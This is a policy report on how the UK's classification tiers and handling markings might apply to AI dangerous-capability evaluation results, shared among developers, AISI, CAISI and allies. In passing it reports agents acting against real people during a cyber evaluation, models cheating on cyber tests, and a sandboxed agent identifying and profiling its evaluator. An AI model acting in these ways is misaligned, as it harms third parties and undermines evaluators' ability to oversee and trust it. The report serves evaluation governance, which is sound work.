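# Marking and sharing dangerous-capability evaluation results: does the UK classification scheme suit AI developers, AI institutes and allied governments?

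## What a dangerous-capability evaluation produces and who needs the results

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has built test suites for cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, the ability to act without supervision and the strength of a model's safeguards. People deciding whether to release a model, or how to defend against it, need the findings, but an attacker could use some of them too. The UK government controls its sensitive information with three classification levels and further markings. The same rules could be used for evaluation results, but whether they fit depends first on what an evaluation produces and who needs it.

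### From a threat to a score

Evaluators identify a way a model might cause harm, design a stand-in task that is safe to run, and estimate the model's capability from its performance on that task. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes these steps in roughly that order.

To test whether a model could break into a company's servers, for example, evaluators can't responsibly let it attack a real company. Instead, they often use a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise from security competitions. Someone builds a small computer system with a deliberate flaw and hides a string of characters, the flag, where only a player who exploits the flaw can read it.

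AISI (2024) ran language models on challenges of this kind. A language model only produces text, so AISI connected each one to a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands, execute Python code and edit files. Evaluators run these commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment described in AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, to keep them away from real systems. The model reads the task, tries something, reads the error message and tries again. It solves the challenge if it returns the flag, which is the same every time, so a program can check the answer. The score is the share of challenges solved, so a model that finds 12 flags out of 40 scores 30%. In 2024 the best models solved more than half of a set aimed at high-school students.

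Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that capture-the-flag challenges are too simple and unrealistic, and that they poorly represent the monitoring a real intruder would face. AISI has therefore built harder tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems and working defences. In spring 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulated attacks from start to finish.

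In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents (models that act by themselves over many steps) had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation, using the internet access it gave them. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened its controls and could resume most of its evaluations.

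A success in such a test reveals more about a model's capability than a failure does. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats results as a lower bound, since a model that completes a task can do at least that much. A model that fails may only have lacked time or tools. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, found that recent models solve more cyber tasks when evaluators allow them to process more text on each attempt. A success can also mislead, because a model that reaches the flag by a shortcut has not shown the skill that the designers wanted to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

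### The parts of a result

A result, in the broad sense, is everything an evaluation produces, and the single sentence that reaches a minister is a very small part of it.

The headline finding states in one sentence what the model can do, for example that it can attack a small simulated network unaided. Ministers, company boards and the public can act on it without knowing much else. It tells an attacker which model to try, but attackers usually know that already. The scores behind the finding show how many tasks the model solved, how hard they were and how other models did. AI institutes use scores to track how fast models are improving, and rival companies use them to compare their own models. Scores are of little use to an attacker. Companies are more likely to misuse them commercially, since a company could present a low score as proof of safety when it shows only that the model failed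 under the conditions of one test.

The method records the test conditions, such as the number of attempts and the computing power allowed. Without it, nobody can tell whether a score of 30% is alarming, particularly because practitioners had not agreed on what makes a good evaluation when *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) appeared. Other evaluators need the method to repeat the test, but a developer that wanted a flattering score could use it to tune a model to the test.

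Elicitation, the techniques evaluators use to draw out a model's full ability, is much more sensitive than the rest of the method. Evaluators may build a better scaffold, train the model further on relevant examples, switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, or test a version that never learned to refuse. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that scaffolding can change performance significantly even when the model stays the same. An evaluator who elicits badly may report that a model is harmless when it is not. A criminal with the same techniques gets a more dangerous model, and Charnock and colleagues warn that custom training data and bypass strategies from an evaluation could aid misuse if they leak.

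Test items are the individual questions and challenges in an evaluation, and a second institute can save a lot of work by reusing them. Publishing them tends to make them less useful, because once they enter training data, a high score may reflect memorisation rather than capability. A well-designed biology question can also reveal hazardous information, which is not a concern with a hacking puzzle written for teenagers.

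Transcripts record what the model wrote and did, step by step. They are the best check on whether a score is valid, because a reader can see whether the model cheated, refused the task or had a broken tool. Charnock and colleagues accept that transcripts are useful for verification but list sensitive information they may reveal, including details about specific pathogens and weaknesses in safeguards. Transcripts may also reveal information about the evaluator. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the organisation by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of its research.

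Finally, a test may find specific weaknesses. Those in the model are mainly jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass its safeguards. The developer needs the exact input to fix the fault, but anyone hoping to misuse the model would want it too. Other weaknesses are in outside software that the model attacked or examined. The software's maintainer can fix these but may not have been involved in the evaluation or even know that it took place.

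### Who needs the results

The developer, meaning the company that built the model, has the strongest claim to nearly all of this information because it decides on release and can retrain the model or repair the safeguards. Rival developers have a narrower claim. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on theirs, and a warning would let them check. But sharing results with them might also reveal how a competitor trains its models. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally pass such knowledge from one to another.

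AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff. Its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and its work includes sharing findings with allies. AISI has to base its advice to ministers on evidence it can check, so it needs methods and transcripts as well as scores. As AISI argued in 2024, state-backed evaluators can also build national security information into their tests. A result may therefore be sensitive because of the information used to build the test, regardless of how the model performed.

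The American counterpart has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. Its current full name is the title of its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new wording matches President Trump's campaign to rename AI "Super Intelligence", described in Hendrix (2026), *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* AISI used its partner's new name in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a post of 12 October. Much of the centre's published work still carries the older abbreviation, CAISI, which is also handier. CAISI needs results to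 judge risks to US national security and to compare American models with those of adversaries. It leads unclassified evaluations; the US government also runs classified tests.

Intelligence and cyber agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and America's National Security Agency (NSA), want to know which software is weak and how soon an adversary could find the same flaw. They can warn the operators of critical systems. But an intelligence agency may also have reasons to keep a weakness secret for its own use, so it is not purely a defender. In the US, a taskforce called TRAINS connects CAISI with the NSA and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. By May 2026, according to NIST, more than 10 agencies were taking part.

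Allied institutes most need methods and test items, so that they can compare a score from Tokyo with one from London. Many of them belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). AISI (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Outside evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, need enough of a developer's earlier results to interpret their own.

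The public, including businesses that buy AI, needs enough information to judge whether companies and governments are handling the risk. Headline findings and scores provide most of it. AISI publishes these in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on research into more than 30 systems.

### How results travel today

Most results exist only because a developer agreed to the test. AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as relying on their goodwill. The American arrangements are voluntary too. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements that provided for access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security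 Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST added that the government and the companies had renegotiated the earlier partnerships.

A third party can interrupt this goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers. It wanted to secure US systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration reversed the request in October, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

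Agreements also set how much access an evaluator gets, which varies widely in practice. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. To define it, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL1 to AL3), each including everything in the previous one.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Suggested use |
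|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send queries and read the outputs and the model's written reasoning, with filters on or off, and can test versions without safety training | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; the model's standing instructions; assertions about internal tests; how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models that pose low risk |
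| AL2 | Grey-box: evaluators can also train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word | Detailed descriptions of internal evaluation methods; settings for tools and text generation | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: evaluators have full access to the model's internal states and to the safety filters themselves | Full internal reports and transcripts; a breakdown of the training data; the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

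The paper matches the levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. It describes AL2 as clearly within developers' reach now, while no outside evaluator appears to have tested a closed commercial model with white-box access. The labels are a little loose, because AL1 is summarised as "minimal information" yet includes the design and performance of the safety filters, which is substantial disclosure on the paper's own scale. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so actual practice has fallen short of even AL1 on time.

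Deeper access should make a result more reliable, but it also makes a leak of the evaluator's files more dangerous. At AL3, those files could include the filters' thresholds and collections of adversarial prompts. Charnock and colleagues propose familiar precautions, including non-disclosure agreements, audit trails, expiring accounts and access limited to what each evaluator's role requires. The access levels cover what a developer gives an evaluator and don't determine who may read the finished result.

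Some of that result reaches the public in a system card, the document a developer publishes to describe a new model and the tests run on it. The developer chooses how much of an outside evaluator's work to include. Institutes also publish some assessments themselves. AISI has done so for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and jointly with CAISI for the Chinese model Kimi K3. Institutes share other findings privately. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes AISI's findings as feeding into day-to-day work with companies, national security partners and international counterparts.

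Developers brief governments directly on the most sensitive findings. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, each using models they had not yet released, independently found flaws in some of the encryption methods that internet security relies on. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The public learned that the flaws exist, that they are mathematical, and that newer "post-quantum" standards do not share them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

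Publishing the methods would have given an attack to anyone able to follow the mathematics, months before most organisations could change their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI expect their own change to run into the first half of 2027. Silence would also have been risky. The two companies pointed out that there are laboratories outside America too, and AISI found that recent downloadable open models match the cyber performance of closed models released only four to seven months earlier. Defenders in this case needed few details, because they can move to the newer standards without knowing the flaw. But a hospital that hears only that an AI model has found a hole in some unnamed product can do nothing, and a notice that names the product and describes the hole will also reach people who want to break into the hospital.

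## How the UK marks and restricts government information

The British government has the same difficulty with many of its own papers. Its general rules for handling them are in the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024), or GSCP. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government, last revised the policy in August 2024, and public bodies were still using it two years later. For example, Registers of Scotland's *Information classification policy* (2026) requires all of that body's employees to follow the GSCP.

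The GSCP covers any information that someone creates, processes, sends or receives while working for the government, and civil servants and contractors must both follow it. It also covers material that outsiders entrust to the government. A transcript from one of AISI's tests falls under the policy as soon as it exists, even if nobody has marked it. Transcripts from a developer's internal tests are covered only if the developer gives them to the government.

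The government sets the three levels by administrative policy rather than statute, and writing SECRET on a page does not by itself make it a crime to pass the page on. Separate laws, such as the Official Secrets Act 1989, create the offences. A marking also does not determine whether the public may see a document. Officials have to consider each request under the Freedom of Information Act on its merits, although the marking may help them judge whether an exemption applies.

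The Cabinet Office sets out six principles. All government information has some value and deserves appropriate protection. Organisations may add to the minimum controls but may not fall below them. Everyone who handles government information has a duty of confidentiality, even for unmarked documents, and must receive training. Protection should be proportionate to the harm a leak would do and to the attackers likely to want the information. Access should be based on genuine need. When the government exchanges information with outside partners, it must respect applicable laws and international agreements.

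### The three tiers

The UK government classifies its information in three tiers: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Unmarked information counts as OFFICIAL. When the government introduced the tiers in 2014, it expected around 90% of its business to be OFFICIAL (Cabinet Office, *Whitehall starts using simpler security classifications*, 2014). The organisation that created the information, called the originator, chooses the tier, and only the originator may change it later. It must consider how much damage a leak would do and who is likely to try to obtain the information.

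| Tier | Damage from a leak | Expected attackers | Vetting for regular access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFFICIAL | No more than moderate, usually short-term damage to people's safety, foreign relations, military operations, the economy or critical infrastructure | Insiders, activists, leakers to the media, competent hackers, criminals and some states | Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) |
| SECRET | A direct threat to someone's life, liberty or safety; serious damage to national security, critical infrastructure, military operations or relations with friendly countries; major harm to work against terrorism, espionage or organised crime | Capable states, state-sponsored groups, some organised crime groups and insiders | Security Check (SC) |
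| TOP SECRET | Possible loss of life; exceptionally grave damage to the armed forces, intelligence operations or alliances; long-term damage to the economy; a direct threat to national security or internal stability | The most advanced hostile states, combining technical attacks with human sources over long periods | Developed Vetting (DV) |

The tests for the three tiers overlap because each includes danger to life. In exceptional cases a leak of OFFICIAL information could threaten a life, a leak at SECRET may threaten one directly, and a leak at TOP SECRET could lead to deaths. Someone who knows only that a leak might kill people also has to consider the attackers before choosing a tier. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance 1.2* (2024), which covers work at SECRET, defines that tier by a serious impact combined with highly capable attackers. TOP SECRET information must also directly support or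 inform the national security of the UK or its allies.

Choosing a tier also means choosing how much to spend on protection. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance 1.5* (2024), written for security staff, likens the threats at OFFICIAL to those facing a large private company, and the department relies on commercially available products to meet them. Foreign intelligence services may still target OFFICIAL information, but the government has decided not to pay for assured protection against them. The Cabinet Office accepts that the most capable states could also obtain SECRET information if they were motivated enough.

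At OFFICIAL, staff use ordinary office software and may email outsiders, subject to local rules. SECRET information must stay on an isolated network and on approved systems such as Rosa, which most government organisations have. Staff may not send it from their normal email accounts or over the open internet, and they usually leave phones and smart watches outside the room where they work on it. Printed copies are numbered, and anyone keeping one for more than five days must enter it in a register. So if AISI marked a set of transcripts SECRET, its researchers could not store them on the office's everyday system or email them to the developer in the usual way.

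The rules for TOP SECRET material are stricter still. Under the Cabinet Office's *Guidance 1.3* (2024), nobody may work on it from home. Anyone carrying papers by hand within the UK normally needs a second escort, and both people must hold Developed Vetting (DV) clearance. Recipients may not destroy their copies without the originator's written approval.

Documents normally keep their own tiers when they are combined, but if the combination reveals something new, that new information may need a higher tier. The Cabinet Office says that raising a whole dataset above the tiers of its parts should not usually be necessary, since leaving the parts where they are lets people share each one at its own tier.

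The vetting differs greatly between tiers. BPSS is a pre-employment check of identity, right to work, employment history and unspent criminal convictions. It is not a formal security clearance, according to the government's *National security vetting* (2024). SC adds a security questionnaire and checks of spent convictions, credit history and MI5's records. DV adds a full review of the person's finances, a detailed interview and further enquiries, including interviews with referees. DV can take over six months, according to the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting*.

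Under supervision, someone with only BPSS may see SECRET material in exceptional cases, and someone with SC may occasionally see TOP SECRET material. Ministers and MPs are mostly exempt from vetting because the UK has long held that it should not vet elected politicians. A minister may therefore read a TOP SECRET finding without being vetted, although the official who delivers it needs DV.

### What the additional markings do

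The tier gives only a rough idea of how to treat a document. A published leaflet and an unpublished report on a company's security can both be OFFICIAL. Some additional markings limit who may have the information, and others identify why it is sensitive or where it came from. In the table, "all tiers" includes OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE.

| Marking | Type | Meaning | Permitted tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| -SENSITIVE | Addition to OFFICIAL | The information is not for public release, is of some interest to attackers, activists or the media, and would probably cause moderate damage if it leaked | OFFICIAL |
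| RECIPIENTS ONLY | Handling instruction | Only named individuals may have it, and the originator controls any further sharing | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, SECRET, TOP SECRET |
| [ORGANISATION] USE ONLY | Handling instruction | It stays within one or more named organisations unless the originator agrees | All tiers |
| HMG USE ONLY | Handling instruction | Departments of His Majesty's Government may share it with each other, but not with outside partners | OFFICIAL, OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, SECRET |
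| EMBARGOED | Handling instruction | It is sensitive until a given date and time, and the document must show how to treat it afterwards | OFFICIAL, OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, SECRET |
| FOR PUBLIC RELEASE | Handling instruction | Anyone may have it | OFFICIAL without -SENSITIVE |
| COMMERCIAL | Descriptor | A leak could cause commercial harm to the organisation or a partner, or terms of confidentiality apply | All tiers |
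| MARKET SENSITIVE | Descriptor | It could move financial markets | All tiers |
| LEGAL PROFESSIONAL PRIVILEGE | Descriptor | It contains confidential legal advice or related communications | All tiers |
| LEGAL | Descriptor | It concerns active or potential court proceedings | OFFICIAL, OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE |
| PERSONAL DATA | Descriptor | It concerns an identifiable living person | All tiers |
| HR / MANAGEMENT | Descriptor | It concerns the workforce or individual staff | All tiers |
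| A codeword | Codeword | A single word in capitals gives security cover to a particular document or event | Any tier, but mostly SECRET and TOP SECRET |
| UK | Prefix | The document is going to a foreign government or international organisation | All tiers |
| REL EU | Releasability marking | The document may go to an EU institution; it also needs the UK prefix | No stated limit; the official example is OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE |
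| UK EYES ONLY, UK/US EYES ONLY, FIVE EYES ONLY | National caveat | Only nationals of the named countries may have it, unless the originator consents | SECRET, TOP SECRET |

The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read* (2024) states that OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is not a fourth tier, although people often talk about it as one. Adding -SENSITIVE leaves the vetting requirement at BPSS and mainly changes how people should handle the information. Under the Cabinet Office's *Guidance 1.1* (2024), they should discuss it only where nobody can overhear, lock up unattended paper copies and, where possible, ask the originator before sending it outside their organisation.

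Handling instructions set how far information may be shared, but they do not change its tier or add technical protection. Marking an email RECIPIENTS ONLY doesn't encrypt it, and a careless recipient can still forward it. Departments can configure software to catch some of these mistakes. Guidance for Microsoft 365, which most public servants use every day, includes settings that automatically limit the distribution of certain marked documents. The government recommended those settings in June 2023 but did not make them compulsory, according to the Cabinet Office's *Information Security Review 2023 Final Report* (2025).

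RECIPIENTS ONLY is the strictest of the standard instructions. Recipients need the originator's formal approval to show the document to a colleague, and should copy the originator in when forwarding it. At meetings, attendees should ask the chair before briefing anyone who is not on the distribution list, and organisers should consider banning phones. The Cabinet Office strongly recommends the marking for a small subset of particularly sensitive information, but each organisation decides whether to use it.

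Descriptors are optional. COMMERCIAL would suit a report that describes how a developer's safety filters work. MARKET SENSITIVE replaces COMMERCIAL when the information could materially affect financial markets, so it would be the right descriptor if the report described an unpublished flaw serious enough to move the company's share price.

Codewords come from a central office, so an organisation can't invent its own. They can also raise the level of vetting required. Someone who needs any access to TOP SECRET codeword material must have DV, whereas SC can be enough for occasional, supervised access to other TOP SECRET material. For SECRET codeword material, a post may require an enhanced form of SC that includes an interview.

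The UK prefix marks a document as British. Many countries have their own freedom-of-information laws, and a foreign official answering a request might otherwise treat the document as one of their own government's. The sender can add a sentence asking the receiving government not to release it without British agreement.

### Why FIVE EYES ONLY starts at SECRET

An organisation can use every standard handling instruction and descriptor somewhere within OFFICIAL, so it can restrict a document quite tightly without classifying it higher. But the Cabinet Office allows national caveats only at SECRET and TOP SECRET, so its policy does not permit the marking OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE - FIVE EYES ONLY.

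The Five Eyes is a long-standing intelligence partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. If AISI wanted to reserve a result for nationals of those countries, it would first have to conclude that the result met the test for SECRET. It would then need the secure network and approved equipment, and staff with regular access would need SC clearance. Wanting to use the caveat would not justify choosing SECRET, because the tier depends on the potential damage and the likely attackers.

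REL EU does not have the same restriction, and the official example puts it on an OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE document. An official can therefore mark a document at OFFICIAL as releasable to an EU institution, but cannot use a caveat at that tier to limit it to particular nationalities. The closest alternative is to name the organisations or individuals who may have the document, though a named organisation may employ people of many nationalities.

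### Building a marking

Suppose AISI is testing an unreleased model and discovers a flaw in software that British and American power companies both use. It decides that the finding is SECRET and wants to tell a few named officials in Washington. It would build the marking like this:

1. It starts with the tier: SECRET.
2. Only certain people may have the finding, so it adds a handling instruction: SECRET - RECIPIENTS ONLY.
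3. If the work has a codeword, such as the invented HERON, that comes next: SECRET - RECIPIENTS ONLY - HERON.
4. A national caveat limits the finding to British and American nationals: SECRET - RECIPIENTS ONLY - HERON - UK/US EYES ONLY.
5. The document is going to a foreign government, so the prefix goes at the front: UK SECRET - RECIPIENTS ONLY - HERON - UK/US EYES ONLY.

When a caveat names several countries, they go in alphabetical order. The Cabinet Office illustrates the full sequence with UK SECRET - CODEWORD - UK EYES ONLY. The example is slightly odd because the UK prefix is for documents going to foreign governments, while the UK EYES ONLY caveat keeps documents away from foreign nationals unless the originator consents.

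The full sequence also does not include a descriptor. Elsewhere in the policy, the descriptor follows the handling instruction, as in SECRET - RECIPIENTS ONLY - COMMERCIAL. But the codeword does too, and the policy has no rule for which goes first when a document has both, so an official would have to ask their security team.

Most markings are simpler. If AISI sent named people at CAISI an OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE report on a developer's safeguards, it could mark it UK OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE - RECIPIENTS ONLY - COMMERCIAL. The marking would need no caveat, and codewords are uncommon at that tier.

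### Need-to-know and need-to-share

Two principles govern who should receive a marked document. Need-to-know limits access to people who require it for their work and have the right clearance. Need-to-share means that people with a legitimate need should get the information, because it has no value to them until they do.

The need to know and the need to share can conflict, but the Cabinet Office makes the second depend on the first, so a person must have a legitimate use for information before anyone has a reason to share it with them. If an evaluation finds a jailbreak, for example, the engineer who can repair the model has a strong claim to see the result, but a government analyst with DV clearance who has no part in the repair does not. At SECRET, staff may not work on a document in front of a colleague who has the clearance but no need to know.

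The limits on sharing tighten as information becomes more sensitive. People may share plain OFFICIAL information across their organisation and with partners without asking the originator. They may share OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE information with colleagues who need it, but should normally ask the originator before sending it outside the organisation. They should not share information marked RECIPIENTS ONLY without permission, because the risk of a leak outweighs any reason to do so.

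The Cabinet Office expects officials to share SECRET information "readily and promptly" with those who need it, including international and commercial partners. It also warns them against over-classifying information as TOP SECRET, because this may slow its circulation.

### How the scheme reached its present form

The three tiers took effect on 2 April 2014, under the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications* (2013). They replaced six levels: Unclassified, Protect, Restricted, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The Cabinet Office explained in *Radical overhaul for Whitehall security* that the old system dated from a time when civil servants worked only on paper, and that applying it to computers had led to unnecessary controls and expensive custom-built systems. Francis Maude, the minister responsible, also complained that officials marked documents too highly instead of managing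 the risk.

The new OFFICIAL tier replaced every level from Unclassified to Confidential, according to *New government security classification scheme goes live* (2014) by ADS, the aerospace and defence trade body. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, asked in *UK* whether Confidential and Restricted documents might move up to SECRET instead, given that NATO and EU treaties still bound the UK to the older levels. Merging the levels simplified the system but left OFFICIAL very broad, covering everything from published leaflets to material that highly capable attackers may want. The -SENSITIVE marking and handling instructions now make many of the distinctions that the old lower levels made.

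The revision that came into force on 30 June 2023 introduced the first standard list of these instructions, along with new definitions of the tiers, recommended behaviour at each tier and more guidance on working from home. It also explained more clearly when to use -SENSITIVE, which the Cabinet Office's *Guidance 1.7* (2024) describes as an attempt to reduce confusion. Departments and their suppliers had 12 months to bring contracts into line.

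The August 2024 revision was smaller. The Cabinet Office stopped allowing RECIPIENTS ONLY on plain OFFICIAL documents, so the marking now requires at least -SENSITIVE. It also relaxed some other rules. For example, staff may now read OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE papers in public places if nobody can look over their shoulder, which the 2023 version of its *Guidance 1.1* prohibited.

It also rewrote the PERSONAL DATA descriptor, after a Cabinet Office review of several serious data breaches recommended describing it more clearly. In one of those breaches, in August 2023, the Police Service of Northern Ireland accidentally published details of about 10,000 officers and staff. The details were in a separate worksheet that the people checking the spreadsheet missed.

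The published documents don't fully agree on where these markings can be used. The main Cabinet Office policy lists PERSONAL DATA twice, once for all tiers and once for OFFICIAL only. The Quick Read allows it at all tiers, as the table above does. A later notice to government buyers, the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy 2023* (2025), still prints the older list, which limits PERSONAL DATA and HR / MANAGEMENT to OFFICIAL and allows RECIPIENTS ONLY without -SENSITIVE. A supplier who relied on that notice could easily use the wrong marking.

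### Markings that organisations create for themselves

Government organisations may define their own descriptors and handling instructions beyond those on the central list. The Treasury announced a new marking in its *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) after two early disclosures of Budget information in November 2025. The *Financial Times* reported a leaked decision about income tax, and the official economic forecast became available online shortly before the Chancellor's Budget speech. Users downloaded the forecast at least 24,701 times after someone first accessed it early.

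The Treasury's response included BUDGET - MARKET-SENSITIVE, a marking for its most sensitive Budget information, with fewer readers and tighter limits on sharing. The GSCP still has only three tiers, so this is better understood as an additional marking, although the Treasury calls it a classification. The Treasury already used named lists for particularly sensitive documents and codenames for some tax and spending measures. In March 2026 the government confirmed that it would record everyone, including ministers, who opens documents with the new marking, according to Parallel Parliament's *Budgets* (2026).

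The two incidents help show what a marking can do. A tighter distribution list might have made the leak to the newspaper less likely, although the inquiry never found the source. A badly configured website caused the early release of the forecast, which a tighter list would not have prevented.

The civil nuclear industry offers a closer parallel to AI, because private companies there also hold hazardous technical information. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has used its own instruction, HANDLE AS SNI (Sensitive Nuclear Information), which appears next to OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE under ONR's *Classification Policy*. ONR's *Classification policy for the civil nuclear industry* also lists categories of sensitive information and the level to apply to each, for use alongside the GSCP. An engineer can therefore look up the kind of document before trying to estimate the damage from a leak. The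 GSCP has no such list for AI evaluations, so whoever marks a result has to work from the general damage tests.

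## Splitting a result into parts and setting the level of each

Before choosing a level, an evaluator has to decide whether to mark the whole report or each part separately. Marking the whole report is simplest, but then all of it takes the level of its most sensitive paragraph. For SECRET material, the Cabinet Office tells staff to mark any file or group of documents with the highest classification it contains. Registers of Scotland applies the same rule to any document or dataset that mixes levels. A 40-page report with one SECRET paragraph therefore becomes SECRET, and a sentence that a hospital needs stays on an isolated network. If the evaluator instead chooses a level for the whole report to suit its headline result, everyone allowed to read that result can also read the transcripts.

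Splitting the result and marking each part separately avoids both problems. Governments already do something like this. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC learned of the December 2026 cryptography flaws from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, still told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use, but he would not name the algorithms.

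### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models, proposed a way to split results. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* covers only biological evaluations: benchmarks, red-teaming exercises (in which people try to get harmful output from a model) and uplift studies (which measure how much a model helps people with a task).

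The Forum sorts 18 kinds of information by who should receive them. Some can go to the public, and some should stay within trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers. The rest should stay private to those responsible for guarding against the model's risks, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency.

| Reporting tier | Information that normally belongs here | Information that may move, depending on the outcome |
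|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question; scientific domain; high-level methods; methods used with public benchmarks; results on public benchmarks; profile of human participants; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main high-level findings |
| Trusted networks | In-depth methods | Full threat models; detailed analysis and interpretation; model enhancements |
| Private | Training data; private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities in the model |

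A threat model describes who might misuse an AI system, how, and with what result. "Model enhancements" is the Forum's term for elicitation techniques.

Under the Frontier Model Forum's precautionary approach, evaluators should share information more widely only when they are confident that doing so is safe. The Forum worries about both dangerous details and "attention hazards", where a report without such details alerts people to a kind of misuse they had not considered. Evaluators using a private benchmark should therefore publish one sample question, with the name of any hazardous virus removed.

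How widely information should be shared can depend on the evaluation's outcome. For example, evaluators should normally name the model they tested, but not if that would point people to an unusually vulnerable one. If that model is already public, however, the Forum leans towards naming it, because outside experts may be able to help. Evaluators can share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. They may also tell trusted networks that a model has an exploitable flaw, as long as they don't reveal the model or the method.

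The Forum lists eight of the 18 items as dependent on the outcome. Its footnotes add two more, the exact field of biology and the participants' profile. An evaluator who wanted to decide every marking before the test would therefore need two markings for each of these ten items.

The experts the Forum consulted disagreed most clearly about elicitation. Many wanted evaluators to publish their techniques, but not enough agreed for the Forum to put the techniques in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing general principles, such as whether the model had tools, or the hours spent on elicitation, and keeping further detail within trusted networks or private.

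Some experts also argued that evaluators should be more open about every part of a result when they claim that a model lacks a capability. Outsiders need to be able to check such a claim because it may support a decision to release the model, and the test has produced little that anyone could misuse. If the model does cross a danger threshold, evaluators may choose to publish little beyond an overall risk level.

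This argument works well for scores and methods. It is weaker for elicitation techniques and test items, because a model's failure shows only what that model did under those conditions, and the same techniques may work on its successor six months later.

The Frontier Model Forum's categories are also somewhat unclear. A test set a company built for itself could count as an in-depth method, which trusted networks may see, or as a private dataset, which they normally may not. The Forum gives proprietary concerns as one reason to keep training data private, and its members would benefit commercially from a broad reading of that reason.

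### Advice from Canada and the Network

The Canadian government's advice, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, starts from the opposite default. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute wrote it, and the government's industry department, ISED, published it. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as a case for maximum transparency.

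The Canadian institute wants evaluators to disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. It also wants nearly every score to come with a confidence interval, a range showing how far the score might shift with a different set of similar questions. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

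ISED lists three things to consider withholding: datasets with hazardous content, findings from adversarial testing that could help attackers, and test sets that developers might train on. Instead of releasing a hazardous dataset, evaluators can explain how they built and checked it, describe its contents in general terms and perhaps write synthetic examples. The institute distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted actors such as governments, and developers, who may need full details of a vulnerability to fix it.

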